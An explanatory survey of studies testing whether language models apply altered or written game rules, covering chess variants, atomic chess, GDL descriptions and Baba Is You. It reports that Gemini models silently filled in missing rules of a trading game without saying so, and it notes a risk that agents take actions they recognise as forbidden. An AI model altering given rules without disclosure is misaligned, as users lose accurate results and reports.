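To separate recall from rule-following, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* compared three classes of 500 positions each. The first class contains familiar openings, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. For the second, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position in the database. These positions are new but still look like chess, with most of the pieces on the board and recognisable rows of pawns. For the third, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of these positions could never arise between sensible players.

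Each model received a position as a one-line text code and had to reply with one move and a short justification. The GPT models answered in September and October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. Except for one version of GPT-5, all ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

| Legal moves | Familiar openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
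| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |

The models gave each move in two notations. The figures for the GPT models use one and those for Claude and Gemini use the other, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's result for scattered pieces is also partly an artefact of a length limit that the researchers set. In 200 of those 500 positions, Claude started reasoning in its answer, against instructions, and the limit cut it off. Excluding those answers, about 46% of its moves were legal.

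The decline from left to right is still large for every model that answered without much reasoning. A model that falls from 97% to 35% when the pieces stand in odd places has not mastered the rules of chess as a competent player has. The decline also means that simply comparing a model's play before and after a rule change would be misleading. If GPT-5, on minimal reasoning, were given the altered knight and the game soon reached positions like those in the second class, a fifth of its moves could be illegal even if the new rule caused no mistakes.

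The study measured the quality of moves in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. A move's loss is how much it worsens the player's position, as evaluated by the Stockfish engine, capped at 1,000, which is also the penalty for an illegal move. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves in familiar openings lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. When the pieces were scattered, the legal moves of all three GPT models without reasoning were no better than random ones. The scattered positions are also harder to play well. Even Leela Chess Zero lost between 4 and 54 centipawns per move, depending on the class.

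### The problem of check

Most of the illegal moves in the scattered positions occurred because the side to move was in check. The only legal moves in check are to move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. Because the researchers placed the pieces at random, the side to move was in check in 54% of these positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar openings and 3.4% of the second class. In one example, White was in check and had a pawn about to become a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, made a capture with a knight. Both moves left the king under attack.

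In the scattered class, 57–97% of illegal moves, depending on the model, came in positions where the model was in check. The share was 97% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made an illegal move in 22% of the positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others, or about two out of 230. This weakens the study's claim that legality is no harder to judge in strange positions, because almost any normal-looking move is legal unless the player is in check.

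Check does not explain the whole decline. Even without the positions that involved a check, GPT-4o's illegal moves rose from 33% to 52% between the second and third classes, and the rate rose for every other model too. The text describing a strange position is also unusual, and a model may split it into unfamiliar fragments. The study did not test other ways of presenting the board. The format could matter a good deal, since o4-mini's results changed greatly with the format of the board in Kolasani and colleagues' games.

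The same weakness appears in real games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues often saw models propose moves that left their own king in check. Most movement rules concern one piece and the squares in its way, but the king's safety depends on every enemy piece on the board. A model could therefore know how the altered knight moves and still overlook its check from b7.

People would probably do better. The study cites a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect checks on a board that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed both groups, but they made errors less than 1% of the time in either format. This was a simplified task, and nobody has given people the scattered positions and asked them for a legal move.

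### What more reasoning buys

GPT-5 gained far more from reasoning than from being a newer model. With little reasoning, it made legal moves 35% of the time when the pieces were scattered, only slightly more often than GPT-4o at 32%. With moderate reasoning, it made no illegal moves in familiar openings or after random moves, and about four-fifths fewer when the pieces were scattered. Its average loss per move fell by 77% in familiar openings, 85% after random moves and 65% with scattered pieces.

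*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* reports that GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per familiar position, 11,800 per position in the second class and 17,000 per position with scattered pieces. Each thousand tokens reduced the loss by 23% in the familiar openings but by only 4% in the scattered positions. The study infers that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

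The legality results, however, are hard to explain by better recall of known positions. The second class contains no position from the database, yet reasoning raised the share of legal moves there from 79% to 100%. One would also expect a low return per token from a model that works things out from the rules. Similarly, a person can reply at once in a familiar opening but has to check each attack on the king in turn when the pieces are scattered. The study's finding that progress is slowing is similarly limited, because it is based on comparing successive GPT models with no reasoning or minimal reasoning, and much of the improvement has come from reasoning.

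Even so, GPT-5 broke a rule in one in eight scattered positions after writing the equivalent of about fifty pages. The study has no results for the reasoning modes of 2026 models, which make legal moves close to 100% of the time in ordinary games, so it is unknown whether they still make illegal moves when a king is in check in a scattered position.

### A network that learned the rules from examples

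General language models learn about chess from game records, books and conversation, and nobody outside the companies that train them knows which positions their training data included. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own network. It is a transformer, the type of network used for language models, but its 270 million weights make it small by current standards. They trained it on about 528 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best. The network had to learn the rules from these examples of good moves because no one gave it the rules, and nothing in its design prevents it from making an illegal move.

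Before training, the researchers removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. This ensured that such positions were new to the network. On 1,000 ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal. With extra pieces on the board, 97.2% were legal, and with two bishops on the same colour, 97.6%. On puzzles with such features, 99.6% were legal, and in all four illegal moves the network moved a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. The network had again broken the rule on king safety, although it handled 338 of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly.

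The most extreme test gave White up to fifteen knights and four rooks against a lone black king. In these positions, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal. A lone king can hardly threaten White's king, so checks and pins can't explain the errors. The network must sometimes have moved a piece in a way that piece can't move, or on to an occupied square. Its moves were also poor, with only 14% among Stockfish's ten best, although with that many knights, many moves may be about equally good.

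Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games, including games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start and otherwise keeps almost all the usual rules. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. In tournaments, the network played against five weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related program. It also played people and other programs on Lichess.

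| Game | Legal moves | Chance of forty in a row | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 97% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 77% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 19% | 6th | 1178 |

The network kept to the rules much better than it adapted its strategy. In Horde, it mostly moved legally but played worse than 92% of Lichess players. In Chess960, it dropped from third place to fifth against Stockfish but kept its rating against the Lichess players. Stockfish calculates its moves afresh from any starting position. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, depend on memorised openings and so lose about as much as it does when the starting pieces are shuffled.

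The network moves legally on 97% of boards with three white queens, although its training data included no such boards. It has therefore learned something general about how pieces move, which counts against the view that networks of this kind can only repeat their training examples. However, it was trained on half a billion examples from chess alone. Most of its unfamiliar positions are also much closer to normal chess than the scattered ones given to GPT-5 and the other general models, so its higher scores do not show that it has learned the rules better than they have.

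The network also had no way to find out that the rules had changed, because its only input is a position. When it played Black in Horde, that input did not include the new aim of capturing every pawn. It still won 76 of 250 such games, perhaps because taking pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too. A person could explain the altered knight to a language model in one sentence, but this network would need new training examples.

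## What happens when one rule of a familiar game is changed?

Researchers ask the same model similar questions under the usual rules and under the changed ones, then compare the scores to separate the effect of the changed rule from the model's ordinary mistakes. They call the changed version a counterfactual task because the model must work out what would follow if one familiar assumption were different.

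The published tests run from 2023 to 2026, and the typical failure changed over that period. GPT-4 could recite an altered starting position, but it judged moves from that position at about chance level. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, from early 2026, clearly used an altered rule, but they chose much worse moves when habits from the familiar game were misleading.

### Knights and bishops on each other's squares

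Wu and colleagues gave four models from early 2023 a chess variant in which the knights and bishops swap starting squares. White's knights start on c1 and f1 and its bishops on b1 and g1, with Black's opposite them. All the pieces move as usual. The models' only task was to read an opening of two moves by each side and answer whether all the moves were legal.

One of the openings was 1.e4 e6 2.Be2 Bc5. It is legal in ordinary chess because the pawn moves open diagonals for the bishops on f1 and f8. After the knights and bishops swap places, those squares hold knights. White's bishops, now on b1 and g1, are blocked by their own pawns, so neither can reach e2 and the opening is illegal. An opening that starts with 1.Ne3 is illegal in ordinary chess but legal after the swap, because a knight starts on f1.

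Each version of the test had 400 openings. According to Wu and colleagues, half were legal only under the ordinary rules and half only under the changed ones. Every question therefore involved prior conflict, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The table shows the scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. The last column shows the scores on the separate check of the new starting squares.

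| Model (2023) | Correct, ordinary start | Correct, swapped start | Named the new squares correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| PaLM-2 (second-largest version) | 48.5% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

Only GPT-4's result is very informative about rule changes, because the other three models did too poorly at ordinary chess for their scores to drop much. GPT-4 named the right squares in all 120 answers of the check, but its 53.6% on the openings is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. When it was not asked to think step by step, its score dropped from 73.8% to exactly 50.0%, which a model could get by answering "no" every time.

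GPT-4 could therefore repeat the new rule without applying it, as is commonly claimed, but it did not simply ignore the change. A model that ignored the swap and applied the ordinary rules as accurately as GPT-4 did in the first column would get only about 12% of the changed questions right. This estimate is rough, because at least one sample question for the swapped game, 1.e4 e6 2.Nfe2 Nc5, is illegal under both sets of rules, but it is still far below GPT-4's 53.6%. Being told about the change seems to have disrupted GPT-4's usual judgments without enabling it to apply the new rule reliably.

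GPT-4 did better on an altered card game. In SET, every card has a number, a colour, a shape and a shading, and three cards form a set if, in each respect, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues reversed the rule for numbers alone, so that exactly two of the three cards had to share a number. GPT-4 was shown twelve cards, told which two belonged to the set and asked to pick the third. It always succeeded under the usual rule. Under the changed rule, it succeeded 61% of the time with step-by-step thinking and 21% without it. A random pick from the remaining cards would succeed 10% of the time.

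GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10 but 39% of the time in base 9. Sixteen worked examples raised its base 9 accuracy to 88%. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in training data because programmers use them. How well a model handles a changed rule therefore depends partly on how often that change appeared in its training data, so results on a well-known chess variant may partly reflect prior exposure.

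Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people may also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if time is short, though not necessarily if they have plenty of time to reason and revise. The bridge experts whose play suffered under modified rules show that people also have habits to unlearn.

### Changes that leave the game the same

Some rule changes let a player translate every position back into the familiar game and answer from memory. Wu and colleagues treat this as a possible flaw in a test, because a model could then answer correctly by recall instead of reasoning. In another group of tests, the announced changes cancel out, and the model's whole task is to notice that the game is equivalent to the familiar one.

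In a conversation with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, Abhijit Mahabal proposed two changes to chess. The knights and bishops trade places in the starting row, and they also trade moves, so that a "bishop" moves as a knight normally does and a "knight" as a bishop does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter passed on the conversation, and the economist Gary Smith described it in an account that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes at length in his blog post *Retroactively Validated Hype*.

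The piece on b1 is now called a bishop but still moves like a knight, and the piece on c1 is called a knight but still moves like a bishop. Every legal move in Mahabal's game is therefore a legal move in ordinary chess, with the same effect. Hofstadter suggested a third change, carving the bishops to look like knights and the knights to look like bishops. The board would then look the same as usual, and only the names would differ.

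o1 missed this both times. In its first answer, it promised new pitfalls and opportunities "that simply don't exist in regular chess". After the third change, it thought for 28 seconds and wrote 1,406 words of advice for a game that it still treated as new.

Smith then asked o1 about tic-tac-toe on a grid rotated 90 degrees to the right before the game starts. The rotation turns rows into columns, columns into rows and each diagonal into the other, so the same eight lines win, and the empty grid looks the same as before. o1 answered that the gameplay "might remain the same", but when Smith asked which direction of rotation would be harder for expert players, it picked left. *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025), another post on Gelman's blog, quotes from Smith's conversations on the same question with o1, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini Flash and the Chinese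 company DeepSeek's chatbot.

In August 2025, Smith put the question to GPT-5, and Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025) prints the lightly edited conversation. GPT-5 replied at once that the rotated game is mathematically the same, but said the rotation would make it harder for people by disrupting their visual habits. Smith then asked it to rank three rotations by how much they would confuse human players. GPT-5 put the right turn first, the left turn second and the half turn last, arguing in part that most people read from left to right. But an empty grid looks the same after any of these turns, so players wouldn't notice them and there is nothing to rank.

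*chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025), which Gelman's blog published later that month, reports no improvement on the earlier attempt. That is a little harsh, because GPT-5 stated plainly what o1 had only partly acknowledged. But GPT-5 failed to apply that statement when the next question assumed the opposite. A comment quoted in the post attributes the errors to poor spatial reasoning. This could explain the tic-tac-toe answers, but the chess example requires only attention to which name goes with which move. Gelman compares the models to a person writing on autopilot, who might give a better answer if told to focus on the question.

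These conversations test whether a model thinks through the consequences of a rule change. That is useful in a game, but it is not the same as following the rules, and none of the conversations required the model to play. A model could miss the point of Mahabal's game and still make only legal moves in it. A person who saw at once that the first two changes cancel out could still move a bishop-shaped piece diagonally out of habit.

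Readers of *Retroactively Validated Hype* tried the questions on later models. One reported that GPT-5.2 in thinking mode got the chess example right. Another found that the default fast version of Gemini 3 "failed miserably", but that the thinking version identified the mistake when asked to repeat the exercise. A third got Gemini 3 Pro to explain correctly why a single turn before the game changes nothing. The second reader also pointed out that the examples were by then online, so a model could have seen the answer in training or found it in a search. These informal results are what one would expect if reasoning helps, but they can't rule out recall. It would be easy to make up a new example, such as a game in which rooks and bishops swap both places and moves.

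### Atomic chess

Atomic chess provides better evidence about recent models, because the change is real and the models have to choose moves. This established variant, which people play on Lichess, uses the board, pieces and notation of ordinary chess, but every capture causes an explosion. It removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and any non-pawn pieces on the eight surrounding squares. A player who blows up the enemy king wins at once. The new rule mainly changes what moves do and how the game ends, but it also makes some moves illegal. For example, a king can never capture, because it would blow itself up.

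Suppose a game starts 1.Nf3 d5 2.Ng5 e5. In ordinary chess, Black's second move is good because it takes space in the centre and opens a line from the queen on d8 to White's undefended knight. If White plays 3.Nxf7, the black king takes the knight, and White has lost a knight for a pawn. In atomic chess, 3.Nxf7 wins the game because the capture removes the white knight, the pawn on f7 and the black pieces next to f7, which are the bishop on f8, the knight on g8 and the king on e8.

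Habits from ordinary chess mislead both players here. White may reject a winning capture, and Black may lose by playing a developing move that would normally be sound. The rules don't require Black to respond to the threat, because the knight on g5 does not put the king in check.

Ryan Co and Karthik Konuganti built a test from positions like the one Black faced and describe it in four related papers from 2026. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, they select positions by variant divergence, their term for how much habits from ordinary chess conflict with the changed rule. They can adjust the divergence to make the test harder. The final set has 200 positions from Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In every position, the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess.

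Co and Konuganti use each position twice, once under each set of rules, and measure how much a model's move reduces its side's estimated chance of winning. If the best move keeps a 70% chance and the model's move leaves 40%, the loss is 30 percentage points. Because the position is the same under both sets of rules, an unfamiliar board can't explain a difference in loss.

Co and Konuganti report in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much on average under atomic rules as under ordinary ones, even though the prompt stated the atomic rule in full. More reasoning reduced the loss under atomic rules but did not close the gap.

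The models made at least some use of the rule. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti report that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the prompt. A model that played entirely from habit would have performed just as well without it. GPT-4's result on the swapped pieces, by contrast, gave no sign that the model could use the new starting position.

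The ratio of 4.6 compares the models' losses under the two sets of rules, so it doesn't show how well they played atomic chess. A model that lost 3 points per move under ordinary rules and 12 under atomic rules would have a ratio of 4, but most of its atomic moves might still be reasonable. The ratio is also close to a worst case, because Co and Konuganti chose positions where habit leads to the best move under ordinary rules and to a severe blunder under atomic rules. When they compared the two sets of rules without selecting positions for this conflict, the effect no longer showed, so the ratio can't predict how a model would do over a whole game.

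Atomic chess may simply be more dangerous than ordinary chess, since a single careless move can blow up the king. Even a player with no habits from ordinary chess might then lose more per move. The unselected comparison is evidence against this explanation, because a more dangerous game should have produced larger losses there too. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because Co and Konuganti selected positions where a natural move is a severe blunder, and such positions are more dangerous than usual. A model or person who had learned only atomic chess would be a useful comparison, because they would face the same dangers without the conflicting habit.

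### Refuting a move and then playing it

Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring error they call unpropagated refutation. The model considers a move, correctly works out why it fails under atomic rules, and then plays it anyway. In the example above, a model playing Black would write that 2...e5 allows the knight to take on f7 and destroy the king, and then choose 2...e5. In the benchmark paper, they call this the main way models fail to combine steps they got right individually.

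This error closely resembles goal neglect in people. With the swapped pieces, GPT-4 could repeat the changed fact, but there was little evidence that it could use it. The 2026 models did apply the rule to the move they were considering, but they didn't base their choice on the result.

In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti attribute the errors to what they call policy-level memorization, meaning that the model has stored a tendency to choose certain moves rather than a passage of text it can repeat. The worst results came where the usual best move was wrong, which fits this explanation. But the errors could also occur because a model comparing many moves in a long chain of reasoning may lose track of which ones it has rejected, much as it may lose track of a piece. If so, models should also play moves they have just refuted in ordinary chess,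 at a similar rate. Co and Konuganti conclude that reasoning models can partly use a changed rule but often fail to carry its consequences through to the choice of a move.

They see the same risk in AI agents, programs that use a language model to operate software tools. An organisation may give an agent a rule that conflicts with common practice, and the agent may recognise that an action breaks the rule but take it anyway. The comparison is reasonable, although a blunder in atomic chess is a legal move, unlike the agent's forbidden action. Atomic chess therefore shows how well models anticipate the effects of a changed rule, but not how often the change would lead them to make illegal moves.

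### The newest models

The altered knight would test that directly, because the usual knight moves become illegal. But nobody appears to have published a test of altered piece moves on the models released in autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ChessBenchLLM rates both models on ordinary chess only. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a second mode of play to Kaggle's contest to make it depend less on a narrow range of openings, but that mode also uses the standard rules.

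*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, reports that evaluations increasingly use Chess960, altered positions and modified forms of the game to rule out memorisation. Most of these changes don't affect how the pieces move. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) did assign unusual moves to chess pieces, such as exactly two squares forward or exactly two squares diagonally, but it hid the rules and asked models to infer them, which is a different and harder task than following a rule in the prompt.

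The horse in Chinese chess could serve as an altered knight. It makes the same L-shaped move, but a piece on the first square of the long arm of the L blocks it. If knights in ordinary chess followed this rule, none could move on the first turn, because their own pawns would block them. White would have sixteen legal first moves instead of twenty, and 1.Nf3, the most popular knight move in chess, would be illegal.

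*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (October 2026) gives models a full set of rules for Chinese chess in the prompt, including this one. But Chinese chess is an old game with a large literature, so a model may already know how the horse moves. One setting hides the board, so it also tests the model's memory of the position.

Regent Chess comes closer to a familiar game with one changed rule. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, tested it on Google's models. A player wins by capturing the opposing piece that has royal status. The king starts with this status, but the player who owns it may secretly transfer the status to any of their other pieces. The pieces are otherwise the same as in ordinary chess, and the model sees the whole board. On every turn, it chooses a move and separately names the opposing pieces most likely to have royal status, with a probability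 for each.

Joshi scored the stated probabilities, not the moves. The penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the truth, so a 90% belief in the wrong piece gets a penalty of 0.81. The baseline is a player who gives every remaining piece the same probability. With sixteen pieces left, that player's penalty is only about 0.004 for each wrong piece. A player who always assumed the king was royal, as in ordinary chess, would do well until the opponent made a transfer and badly afterwards.

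On new games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than this even-handed player by 0.053 on average. Joshi rebuilt the harness and ran the old and new versions on the same day with the same named model. The new harness reduced the deficit by 0.043. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still did slightly worse than the even-handed player, and Gemini 3.7 did slightly better. Joshi warns against attributing the difference between them to the newer release, because the two models also belong to different product tiers.

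Joshi also asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to give a probability for every opposing piece still on the board. In the first 25 turns, it produced a valid answer only 25% of the time, compared with 90% when it could name just a few candidates. Most invalid answers included a piece that was no longer on the board or left out one that was still there.

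## Can models work out legal moves from written rules alone?

A model that plays altered chess can still rely on what it learned about ordinary chess for most of its moves. To find out what it can do with written rules alone, researchers can test it on less familiar games, or disguise the names in the rules to make the game harder to recognise. The field of general game playing already has many suitable games, with rules precise enough for a program to check every answer.

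### The game description language

According to *Regular Games* (2025), general game playing became an established field with the publication of the Game Description Language (GDL) and an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2016. GDL can describe any finite game without chance or hidden information. It has no built-in concept of a board, a piece or counting, so a description of chess has to state that rank 2 comes after rank 1. Ludii, a later language, has common game concepts built in.

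A GDL description consists of facts and rules. The fact `(cell 2 3 x)` could mean that row 2, column 3 of a tic-tac-toe grid contains an x. A rule derives new facts from existing ones, as in this example:

```
(<= (row ?m ?s)
    (true (cell ?m 1 ?s))
    (true (cell ?m 2 ?s))
    (true (cell ?m 3 ?s)))
```

The arrow means "if", and a question mark marks a variable. Under this rule, symbol *s* fills row *m* if it is in all three cells of that row. If the second row contains three x's, the rule produces the fact `(row 2 x)`. It also produces a fact for a row of three blanks, so the rule for winning must specify a row of x's or o's.

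A few keywords have a fixed meaning, and they correspond closely to the five parts of a rule set.

| Keyword | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| `init` | a fact that is true at the start |
| `legal` | a move that a player may make in the current state |
| `does` | the move that a player has chosen |
| `next` | a fact that will be true after the move |
| `terminal` | the conditions that end the game |
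| `goal` | how well each player has done |

*Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) explains that a rule for `legal` can't refer to `does`. Anything that matters from earlier moves therefore needs its own fact in the state.

Suppose White opens the altered chess game by moving the knight from b1 to c4. With numbers for the files, this is `(does white (move knight 2 1 3 4))`. One rule then applies to the square that the knight left:

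```
(<= (next (cell ?u ?v blank))
    (does ?player (move ?piece ?u ?v ?x ?y)))
```

The move matches the second line with *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, so b1 will be blank in the next state. Other rules have to put the knight on c4, pass the turn to Black and carry over the 62 squares that the move didn't touch. GDL discards the old state after every move and treats anything that no rule derives as false, so without a rule for carrying squares over, all the other pieces would vanish.

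An ordinary general game player can use a logic interpreter to derive the legal moves exactly, but a language model without such a tool has to work them out itself.

### Four tasks on 35 games

For their February 2026 study, Świechowski and colleagues chose 35 of the 86 game descriptions they had collected from online repositories. They took the top ten on each of five criteria, including the size of the game state, how much it changes with each move, and how well or badly models had done in a trial run. The games include Connect Four, checkers, chess, versions of Othello and Pac-Man, and a Rubik's Cube. Because the selection deliberately favoured extremes, the averages may not apply to games in general.

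The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, all from 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. Each received the raw GDL description, without an English translation or worked examples, and had to reply with only the answer. The answer-only requirement was a greater handicap for Llama, because the other three can reason before answering.

Świechowski and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The overlap, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of items that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. The exact-match score is the share of answers that are completely right. In the altered chess game, an answer that listed all sixteen of White's possible first pawn moves but none of the four knight moves would have an overlap of 16/20, or 80%, and would not be an exact match.

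Overlap can be flattering when the answer is a state. A model that ignored a chess move and returned the old position would be wrong about only two squares, giving an overlap of 62/66 = 94% for the board. Llama had an overlap of 97% when predicting the next chess position, but it got the whole position right only 15% of the time. The exact-match averages over all 35 games are more informative:

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
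|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List all legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

In the last two tasks, the model also had to work out the starting state from the description, which caused much of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% when it was given the current state, but 86.3% after a single move from the start, 73.4% after five moves and 70.3% after ten. If each further move had carried the same risk of error as when the model was given the current state, the score after ten moves would have been about 58% (0.863 × 0.956⁹). The slower decline suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain games.

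### One legal move or all of them

Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves perfectly in every test case for 23 of the 35 games. It was right less than half the time in six games: chess, three versions of Othello, platformJumpers and a snake game. Scores for individual games are multiples of 5%, which suggests twenty test cases per game, so its 15% for chess probably means three perfect lists out of twenty.

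Chess and Othello are probably hard because whether a move is legal can depend on distant squares. In Connect Four, a player can drop a piece into any column that isn't full. In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the model has to check up to eight directions from each empty square. In chess, a move can be illegal because of an enemy piece on the far side of the board. But the difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-OSS 120B was weaker overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro but beat it on all three versions of Othello. In platformJumpers, GPT-OSS 120B was right in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for Gemini.

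Listing every legal move is harder than finding one because the model has to check every possibility. A player who needs only one move can choose an easy one, such as a pawn move that clearly doesn't expose the king. A full list also has to account for pinned pieces, castling and every other special case. If a model has a 94% chance of finding each of thirty legal moves, independently of the others, it will find all thirty only about 16% of the time (0.94³⁰). Gemini's errors were probably less evenly spread than this, since its average overlap on chess was 78%, well below 94%.

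Predicting the next state is easier than working out the legal moves because the move is already given, and only the rules it triggers can change the state. Świechowski and colleagues suggest it is also easier because a state forms one coherent whole, while each legal move is a separate idea.

In the task where the model chose its own moves, Gemini's average overlap on chess was 91.5%. Any sequence with an illegal move scored zero on both measures, so more than nine in ten of Gemini's five-move sequences must have been legal throughout. These games began from the usual starting position, so Gemini could have played a memorised opening without using the rules. Still, the 15% figure clearly can't be read as the share of its moves that would be legal in a game.

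### Games under other names

A description that uses the word "rook" may prompt a model to recall how rooks move instead of applying the rules it has been given. Świechowski and colleagues therefore replaced every name in the descriptions except the keywords, without changing the logic of the games. They used numbered placeholders in one version ("cell" became "term12"), unrelated dictionary words in another (such as "openvessel"), and random strings in a third (such as "AoinIj6"). The table shows how often the models then gave exactly the right state after five moves.

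| Names in the description | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still got most of the states right when the names were replaced with random strings, and its drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.11). On chess, it scored 65% with the original names and 55% with random strings, a difference of about two cases in twenty. This is good evidence that it could work out the effects of moves from the rules, although a model might still recognise chess from the structure of its description.

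Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild, which is fair for the Gemini models but not for GPT-OSS 120B. That model lost about four-fifths of its score when random strings or placeholders replaced the original names, and nearly all of it when dictionary words did. Helpful names also seem to matter more in longer sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 percentage points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten.

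Dictionary words had the lowest average for every model. The study attributes this to their everyday meanings interfering with the rules, a problem random strings don't have. Placeholders have a different disadvantage, because names like "term12" and "term13" are easy to mix up. The difference between dictionary words and placeholders could be chance for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the effect is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B.

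The dictionary words were also mostly irrelevant rather than misleading. Calling a cell an "openvessel" doesn't imply anything false about how the game works. A stronger test would swap the names "rook" and "bishop" without changing how either piece moves, so that the model's knowledge of chess suggested the wrong moves. The study reports results for renamed games only on predicting states, so it doesn't show how much Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on familiar names when listing legal moves.

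### Correcting the rules and other errors

The most revealing errors came from a trading game called farmers. Its description seems to lack two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any other kind already held. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified these rules as missing. But in the tests, the two Gemini models produced game states as if the rules were there, so those states were wrong under the description as written.

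Friends with an incomplete leaflet might well fill the gap in the same way, and their game might be better for it. But they would probably discuss it first, whereas the models changed the rules without saying so. A general expectation about how trading works misled the models, so a game can produce prior conflict even if it isn't a variant of a familiar one.

In two small versions of checkers, the Gemini models often kept facts about the white squares that should have disappeared after the first move. The starting state describes both the black and the white squares, but the rules carry over only the black ones. Keeping the white squares is a failure to apply the rules of GDL, but it would not affect play, since the pieces never use those squares.

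In battlebrushes, players can move in only four directions, but the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. Both Gemini models had listed the legal moves in this game perfectly, so the diagonal moves must have appeared when they were making up their own sequences. A model can evidently follow a movement rule when listing legal moves but break it when it also has other things to do. People show a similar pattern in goal neglect.

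Other errors were only in the format, such as writing `score (blue, 5)` instead of `(score blue 5)`. In battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly identified all the right facts but misplaced the brackets, which scored zero. Battlebrushes and the two small versions of checkers account for more than a quarter of its wrong answers on the state after five moves. Its average of 73.4% therefore probably understates how well it followed the games.

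### Rules that change during play

Baba Is You is a puzzle game whose rules are spelled out in word blocks on the level's grid. For example, the row WALL IS STOP makes walls solid. If the player pushes one of its blocks out of line, the rule stops applying and the player can walk through walls. The row WALL IS YOU puts the player in control of the walls.

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game to test what happens when a word's meaning conflicts with a rule. They generated 45 levels with rules that fit common sense, 45 with rules that go against it, such as LAVA IS SAFE, and 50 in which the rules have to change partway through. People watched a tutorial video before playing. The table shows the share of levels solved by people and by three models from late 2025 that answered directly with moves.

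| Player | Rules fit common sense | Rules go against it | Rules change during the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
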